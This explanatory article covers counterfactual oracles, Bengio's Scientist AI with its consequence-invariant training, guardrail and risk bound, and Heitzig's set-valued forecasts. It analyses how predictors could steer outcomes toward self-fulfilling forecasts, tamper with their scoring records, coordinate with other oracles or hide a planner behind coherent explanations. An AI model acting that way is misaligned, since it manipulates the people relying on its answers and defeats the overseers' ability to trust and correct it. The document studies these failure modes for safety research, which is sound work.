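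People who want an oracle to save them work also need it to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what humans would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. One entry asked the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum in a future period. If the device erases the answer, researchers write as usual, and software measures how closely the prediction resembles their posts. Otherwise, they can read the predicted posts at once and build on them.

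Heitzig's objection is strongest when a forecast has to be accurate after publication, as when a newspaper wants readers to be able to rely on its figures. Hudson and Treutlein suggest a partial remedy, in which the oracle predicts what would happen if people read a much simpler predictor's forecast instead of its own. If the simple predictor always said $100 for the share in the earlier example, the oracle would answer $110. Publishing $110 would bring the price to $118, an error of $8 rather than the $10 error from publishing $100. Operators could train the oracle for this by publishing the simple forecast whenever the device erased the oracle's.

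### Slow outcomes and repeated questions

Operators can't score a forecast until its outcome arrives, so an oracle that made ten-year forecasts and learned only from erased answers would spend its first decade untrained, while people read 99% of what it wrote. Trazzi adds that the zeros for answers people read could mislead the oracle if its training treats them as real scores. Zero is the best possible squared-error score, so every forecast people read would look perfect. Another participant in the discussion suggested skipping the training update for those answers. They also proposed training the oracle in advance until it is useful, then using erased answers only to keep it up to date.

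People whose answer has been erased will also want to ask again, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Suppose investors kept putting the share question to identical oracles until one answer got through. Each erased forecast would then be scored against a price that a later oracle's published forecast had already moved, so the only forecast that scored well would be $150, the fixed point the design was meant to avoid. Rewording the question does not help. Hudson and Treutlein warn that answers to related questions can reveal a hidden answer, which would let the oracle influence the outcome used to score it.

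Armstrong and O'Rourke allow operators to ask many questions under a single erasure event and add up the scores. This could reduce leaks if the operators grouped related questions so that the device erased either all of their answers or none. It does not reduce the average number of questions needed for 100 scores.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. People would never lose a real answer, but the oracle's prediction of what happens when nobody reads the answer would be only as good as that model.

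### Several oracles at once

Erasing one oracle's answer has little effect if people can read another's. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people can probably read the other's.

In the share example, suppose each of two companies erases 1% of its oracle's answers independently, and either forecast alone is enough to move the price. When one company erases a forecast, there is a 99% chance that people read the other company's forecast. The best answer for each oracle is then

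0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (30 + 0.8 × the other oracle's forecast).

If both oracles follow this rule, they settle at about $148, close to the fixed point of $150. Ordinary training on the erased cases would move them in the same direction, even if they never reasoned about each other. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that the companies could share one random device, so that both answers would disappear together. Both oracles would then do best by announcing $100. But every developer of an influential oracle would have to cooperate, and people may not even agree on which systems count as oracles.

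In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break Oracles*, Armstrong concedes that oracles able to coordinate without communicating could defeat both designs. Doing so would take far more than accurate forecasting, because the oracles would have to persuade people to build an AI system that rewarded them.

### Whether ordinary training already does this

Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that such a procedure is close to existing practice. Engineers often label a sample of the cases a deployed system has handled and continue training on them. In Dai's account, erasing an answer means choosing that question for training. The crucial condition is that the oracle's answer doesn't affect the outcome used to score it. A company already meets this condition if it trains a forecaster on events settled before anyone read its forecasts. It needs only 100 questions to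 get 100 scores, and it doesn't have to hide answers that people want.

Random erasure still has an advantage, because the device selects which answers to erase after the oracle has given them. If the oracle cannot predict the selection, the erased answers are a fair sample of all its answers. But the sample may be too small to rule out rare failures. If the operators found nothing wrong with 100 erased answers, up to about 3% of all answers could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level. That would be nearly 300 of the 9,900 answers that people had read.

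Hudson and Treutlein point out that training on past events does not settle whether a model will forecast the price if nobody reads its answer or the price that will actually result. Erasing forecasts on live questions does test this. Asked about the share, a model that forecast the actual price would give nearly $150. If the device then erased the forecast, the price would average $100, and training would correct the model.

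Scoring only the erased cases does not rule out a model that aims for a small recorded error and would tamper with the record if it could. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised this risk in reply to Dai's post, which had relied on a simple, isolated scoring program to prevent it. Dai added that even a model that aimed for real accuracy might try to change the outcome to match its answer. Dai concluded that developers would need a model that minimizes its error while acting as if it could not affect the outcome, and doubted that training would easily produce one.

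## Predictors trained without feedback from their consequences

Erasing answers gives developers a safe way to score an oracle, but only on the few answers that nobody reads. Bengio and colleagues instead propose releasing answers after a safety check and keeping what happens next out of the training. Their design, the Scientist AI, is a project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

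In this design, software rewrites the training texts as records of who said what, a predictor learns from those records, and separate code then decides which predictions to release.

### Records of what people said

A model trained to continue ordinary text learns to repeat false claims and to imitate people pursuing goals. In the Scientist AI's training data, "the Earth is flat" would become a record that a certain society published this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. The software may present something as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement.

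*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on this text would become more likely to generate the same claim. A predictor trained on attributed records would mainly learn more about the people who make the claim.

The predictor, Q, receives a statement y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its training target is the Bayesian posterior,

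Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which assigns a probability to every possible causal explanation of the world before the predictor sees any data, and gives higher probabilities to shorter ones. Training reduces an error measure, J, that is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question.

Whenever a record contains a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. Suppose a company says its drug is safe. The drug's actual safety would help explain the company's statement, the trial results and any patient complaints, so the predictor can learn about it from all of them. A second network, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that might matter to a question, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Users then ask whether the drug is safe rather than what somebody would say about it.

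Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of its computation. It can still be wrong. If nearly every source on a subject repeats the same false claim, and nobody has made direct measurements, the simplest explanation of the records may be that the claim is true. The paper also sets requirements for rewriting the texts but doesn't provide a finished method.

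### What the training may not use

Training is consequence-invariant if no part of it rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of its answers. This includes predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones.

| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a predictor for events that followed its answers | Training it to forecast what would follow an answer or an action |
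| Choosing between checkpoints (saved versions of the predictor) by their errors after deployment | Choosing between checkpoints by their errors on the fixed dataset |
| Feeding the results of its answers back into the same training run | Adding those results to the dataset for a later run |

Choosing checkpoints by their errors after deployment can reward predictors for steering outcomes toward their predictions, even though it can look like ordinary quality control. For example, a newspaper that keeps the forecaster with the better record may be keeping the one whose published forecasts influenced the outcomes.

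Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition based on symmetry. In their example, a counter moves one step left or right each turn along a numbered line. If the published forecast for a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, the chance of that step equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could push the counter toward +10 by announcing 75% whenever it was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right, and its record would still look perfectly calibrated.

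Swapping left and right in both the forecasts and the steps gives a mirrored future that was just as likely as the original before anyone made a forecast. A predictor with no preference between the two futures should therefore behave the same after the swap, so it must give a step to the right at +5 the same probability as a step to the left at −5. The predictor that pushes toward +10 fails this test because it announces a 75% chance of a step to the right at both +5 and −5. A predictor that pushes toward 0 passes because the swap leaves its behaviour unchanged.

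Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process rather than of every predictor it produces, because an imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors. Training could produce a predictor that pushes toward +10 by accident, but it must be no more likely to produce that predictor than its mirror image.

### Forecasting the effect of an answer

The predictor must account for the effects of its answers, or its forecasts will be wrong whenever people react to them. In Bengio and colleagues' approach, it treats each possible answer as an intervention, written do(q), that sets the published number to q.

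A predictor can treat its own hypothetical announcement as evidence or as an intervention. Suppose the records show that careful forecasters announced 90% mainly at weak banks. If the predictor treats its own announcement of 90% as one more such record, it will infer that the bank was weak. Under an intervention, it assumes that the number was set without regard to the bank's condition. The announcement can then change what depositors do next, but it is not evidence about the bank's past.

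For the original bank, an accurate predictor would give a 25% chance of a run after do(30%) and a 72% chance after do(70%). With enough such questions, the code around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, can trace the whole reaction function. It then looks for a forecast that satisfies

q = Q(run | x, do(q)).

The solutions are the fixed points, which for this bank are 10%, 60% and 90%. A stop-gradient prevents training from adjusting the predictor through the effects of the published number.

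This lets the predictor know about an influence without being trained to use it, but it depends on the predictor being right about the effects of announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues describe how to ensure this accuracy as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. That would teach the predictor that announcements can have effects, but not how strongly a particular bank's depositors would react.

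If no forecast would be correct once released, the scaffold can release the one closest to the result it would produce. In the bank example, regulators guarantee deposits if the forecast reaches 50%. A forecast just under 50% leads to a 70% chance of a run, a gap of about 20 points, while a forecast of 50% leads to a 10% chance, a gap of 40 points. The scaffold would therefore release the first forecast, leaving the bank without its guarantee and with seven times the risk of a run, because the rule selects only for accuracy.

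### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm are higher with release by at least a threshold α. The next table uses α = 0.5.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
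|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Release |

This measure allows only small increases in the chance of a rare disaster, but larger increases in the chance of a harm that is already likely. The answer in the last row is released even though it adds ten percentage points to the chance of harm, far more than either of the other answers.

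Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1, every one would pass, but together they could raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment. Their comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for a hospital waiting for a drug warning.

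The same check can apply to actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares those estimates with preset limits. Lu and Bengio treat the predictor as one layer of protection, alongside independent checks, restricted permissions and human review.

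The guardrail is designed to choose outputs for their consequences, so Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent. However, its goals would be written in code that people can inspect rather than hidden in the predictor's weights.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training involves chance, from the network's random starting weights to the order of its data. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, after passing through its own guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The comparison is with a system that never answers. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

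probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have random weights, before any training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 100%, which gives no protection.

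In every band, the dangerous share at the start is at most R_shell, and the share during training is at most C_bad times the share at the start. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad times R_shell. The proof assumes that a limit such as C_bad exists. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small but do not prove it.

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one hypothetical example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger at all 10,000 moments. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

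Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. If 1% of the predictors in a band had a single blind spot that covered all 10,000 moments, the dangerous share could be 1%. A simple mistake would be enough to disable the guardrail completely. If a predictor had not learned that its answers affect anything, it would give the same chance of harm whether the scaffold released an answer or withheld it, so the scaffold would release every answer. Bengio and colleagues present their figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not require independence, but the case for a tiny R_shell is much weaker without near-independence.

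Bengio and colleagues argue, in discussing C_bad, that consequence-invariant training has no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. For example, a network that learned to search among possible plans might predict people's behaviour better, and training would favour it for its accuracy. If such networks were also more often dangerous, C_bad would be large even though no consequence ever entered the training. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous network would still have to keep giving false estimates of harm, which the training objective penalizes. That reply is strongest if the training questions cover the situations in which the network would mislead people.

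Nobody can currently measure either factor for a capable predictor. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot collect a random sample of low-loss networks and count the dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt the limit on C_bad. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, so it will be safe if the posterior behind the guardrail is safe. This argument does not depend on dangerous predictors being rare, but it does not cover the imperfect predictors that any real training run produces.

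LawZero's public statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the organisation's result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem does not establish this, because it does not compare the predictor's accuracy with that of models trained in other ways.

### Harms outside the bound

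The bound covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. An attacker could still ask an honest predictor which of several attacks would do the most damage, and an accurate answer would help them. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and block questions about what an expert would do, since the answers could include dangerous instructions.

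The bound also does not cover mistakes caused by gaps in the data. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the posterior's probabilities, not the true ones, so a predictor that overlooks a hazard does not count as dangerous if the data contain no evidence of it. They do not analyze agents built on top of the predictor or several predictors whose answers affect one another, leaving both cases to later work.

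A predictor's answers might also depend on information in the network that its explanations leave out, because the Explainer can list only facts that a sentence can express. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. The 2026 paper is more cautious and accepts that the network could contain a hidden planner that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It relies on the bound to make this unlikely, so doubts about R_shell and C_bad apply here too.

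### Earlier answers in later data

The mathematical model excludes any effect of a predictor's answers on its own training data, but it does not exclude effects of earlier predictors' answers. When developers train the next predictor, their larger dataset may include events that the previous one helped to cause.

Plain retraining can raise the newspaper's forecasts for the original bank from 65% to 90% without rewarding anyone for causing runs. The Scientist AI has an advantage here because its records can include both the newspaper's announcement and what followed, so the next predictor can learn that the announcement was one of the causes.

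The predictor can learn how depositors react to published forecasts only if those forecasts varied. After years of forecasts near 90%, it would have to guess how depositors would react to 10% from what it knew about depositors elsewhere, and the scaffold might never discover that a forecast of 10% would also be correct. Developers could supply the missing data by publishing different forecasts for a few randomly chosen banks.

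A predictor could also count its predecessor's answers as independent evidence. If twenty articles repeat a forecast without citing its source, the data will contain twenty sources that seem to agree independently. Attribution prevents this double counting only when the software can trace each repetition to the original forecast.

### People who choose between predictors

In their outline of the design, Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future predictors. Developers can follow that rule in their own laboratories but cannot impose it on customers, who will move to the supplier with the best record. At the first calm bank, that supplier could be one that announces 0% instead of the correct 40%.

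A single round of this selection can do only limited harm. If a customer tries ten independently trained predictors and keeps one, the risk that it is dangerous is at most ten times the risk for a single predictor, because it can be dangerous only if at least one of the ten is. A risk of one in a billion would rise to at most one in a hundred million. Repeated selection is more serious. If developers made ten variations of the best predictor, kept the best of those, and did this ten times, they could multiply the risk by as much as ten billion.

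Even a very small bound would not prevent milder steering. A predictor can announce 0% instead of 40% without an elaborate plan. This may be a common error among imperfect predictors, so choosing between even two of them could favour the one that makes it. Customers could avoid this by comparing suppliers on forecasts that stay sealed until the events are over.

### A rule that leaves no choice

If several forecasts would come true, the scaffold still has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit rules that people can audit, and these rules may favor the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm.

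In Heitzig's example of a startup founder, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% for the company's success would each be correct once announced, so the rule determines which one the scaffold announces. If the designers count the company's failure as the harm, the scaffold should announce 90%. If they count large losses by investors, it might announce 10%, because fewer people would then invest. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50%, the scaffold would announce 80%. That forecast is unstable in the same way as the original bank's 60%, because repeated forecasts starting slightly below it would fall to 10%.

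Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities. A natural first requirement is that the set contain the probability that results from announcing it, but this does not determine which set to report. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet the requirement and are the same size, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0% to 100% also meets it, but is useless because it excludes no probability.

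Heitzig therefore sets a stricter requirement. A reader may narrow the answer to any part of C and act on that part. If f(C′) is the probability that results when people act on a part C′, the answer must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The set C contains exactly the probabilities that could result from reading some part of it. One part is the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so C always includes the probability that would result if no forecast were given.

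A smallest set of this kind always exists. For any set C, let F(C) be the set of all results of acting on parts of C. A larger set has more parts, so F(C) never shrinks when C grows. Let M be the intersection of all sets C that contain F(C). F(M) lies inside each of these sets, so it lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). F(M) is therefore one of the sets whose intersection is M, so M lies inside F(M) and the two are equal. This is the Knaster–Tarski theorem, and unlike the 1954 proofs it does not require people's reactions to be continuous.

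No single forecast is correct for the bank with the deposit guarantee, but a set of forecasts can be. Announcing 70% leads to a 10% chance of a run, while announcing 10%, or nothing, leads to a 70% chance. If regulators who hear both figures either give the guarantee or do not, the chance is still 10% or 70%, so the smallest correct set contains just those two numbers.

To find the founder's answer, the oracle builds a set of probabilities. It starts with the company's chance of success if the oracle announces nothing, which Heitzig sets at 40%. Announcing 40% would discourage people and reduce the chance to 31%, so the oracle adds 31% to the set. Announcing 31% alone would lead to 23%, and announcing both 40% and 31% would lead to 27%, so it adds those too. The process continues until the set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, along with scattered values up to 40%.

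Such a set is awkward to report, and finding it can be very slow because there are so many subsets to consider. Four values have 16 subsets, and 16 values have 65,536. Reporting only a range is simpler, and the range is easy to calculate under two conditions. A higher single forecast must never lead to a lower probability, and a range must never cause a reaction that no single forecast within it would cause. The oracle can then start with the probability if it made no forecast, calculate the probability that would result from forecasting that value, and repeat until it reaches a fixed point. The range runs between the starting probability and that fixed point.

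For the founder, these forecasts would fall from 40% to 31%, 23%, 17% and 14%, approaching 10%. She does not quite meet the second condition because Heitzig assumes an ambiguous answer unsettles her, but her smallest correct range is still 10% to 40%.

### What the founder loses

The next table uses Heitzig's formula for how the founder and her investors react.

| What the oracle announces | Company's actual chance of success |
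|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 10% to 40% | 22% |
| 10% to 90% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% |

The range of 10% to 40% is correct, but hearing it nearly halves the company's chance of success. It also doesn't show the founder that a forecast of 90% would have come true. Heitzig thinks this omission is right, because someone who started from 40% and kept asking would never reach 90%. The variant that includes every fixed point gives a range of 10% to 90%. This shows her that more optimistic outcomes are possible, but leaves the company's chance of success about where it would have been without an answer. Giving a range keeps the oracle from choosing her future, but it also means she doesn't get the 90% forecast, which would have helped her most.

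A range can also fail to settle a decision. An investor who will back only companies with at least a 30% chance of success can't decide based on a range of 10% to 40%. This may be useful in a guardrail. If the estimated chance of harm runs from 1% to 8% and the limit is 5%, the system can refer the decision to a person.

A fixed rule also doesn't remove every opportunity to steer, because the range depends on the oracle's estimates. Suppose another founder's company reacts to single forecasts in the same way, but she meets both of Heitzig's conditions. Her range is 10% to 79% if the oracle estimates a 79% chance without a forecast, but 81% to 90% if it estimates 81%. The oracle could therefore replace a discouraging answer with an encouraging one by shifting its estimate two points.

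Training on outcomes would not easily correct such a shift. Heitzig suggests scoring the network on the ordinary probabilities it gives for the event under each hypothetical answer, and using separate code to calculate the set, which avoids the difficulty of scoring sets. But each event provides an outcome only for the answer that people heard, and Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to the other answers as an open question. Leaving a random sample of questions unanswered would at least test the estimates of what happens without a forecast.

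### Criticism and progress

The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that even if it succeeded, it would lead to the same failures as building agents. It also objects to an AI that predicts the world but cannot model itself. The 2026 design avoids this objection because its predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. The concern about what would follow from success is harder to dismiss, because a predictor good enough to guide an agent would make that agent more capable.

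Bengio now believes that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. The July paper does not prove this and leaves the safety of such agents to future work. Wiblin also reports that critics worry that frontier models are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that the Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter.

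In late November 2026, *Research*, LawZero's online list of its work, included no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. Heitzig's evidence for set-valued answers is a calculation about an invented startup and doesn't involve a trained oracle.

A full test would be expensive because the design requires training the predictor from random weights, not from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, in which researchers would further train an existing model on attributed records with the new objective. They could then check whether it became more accurate or less deceptive. The experiment would not test the bound, however, because R_shell describes networks with random weights, and an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.
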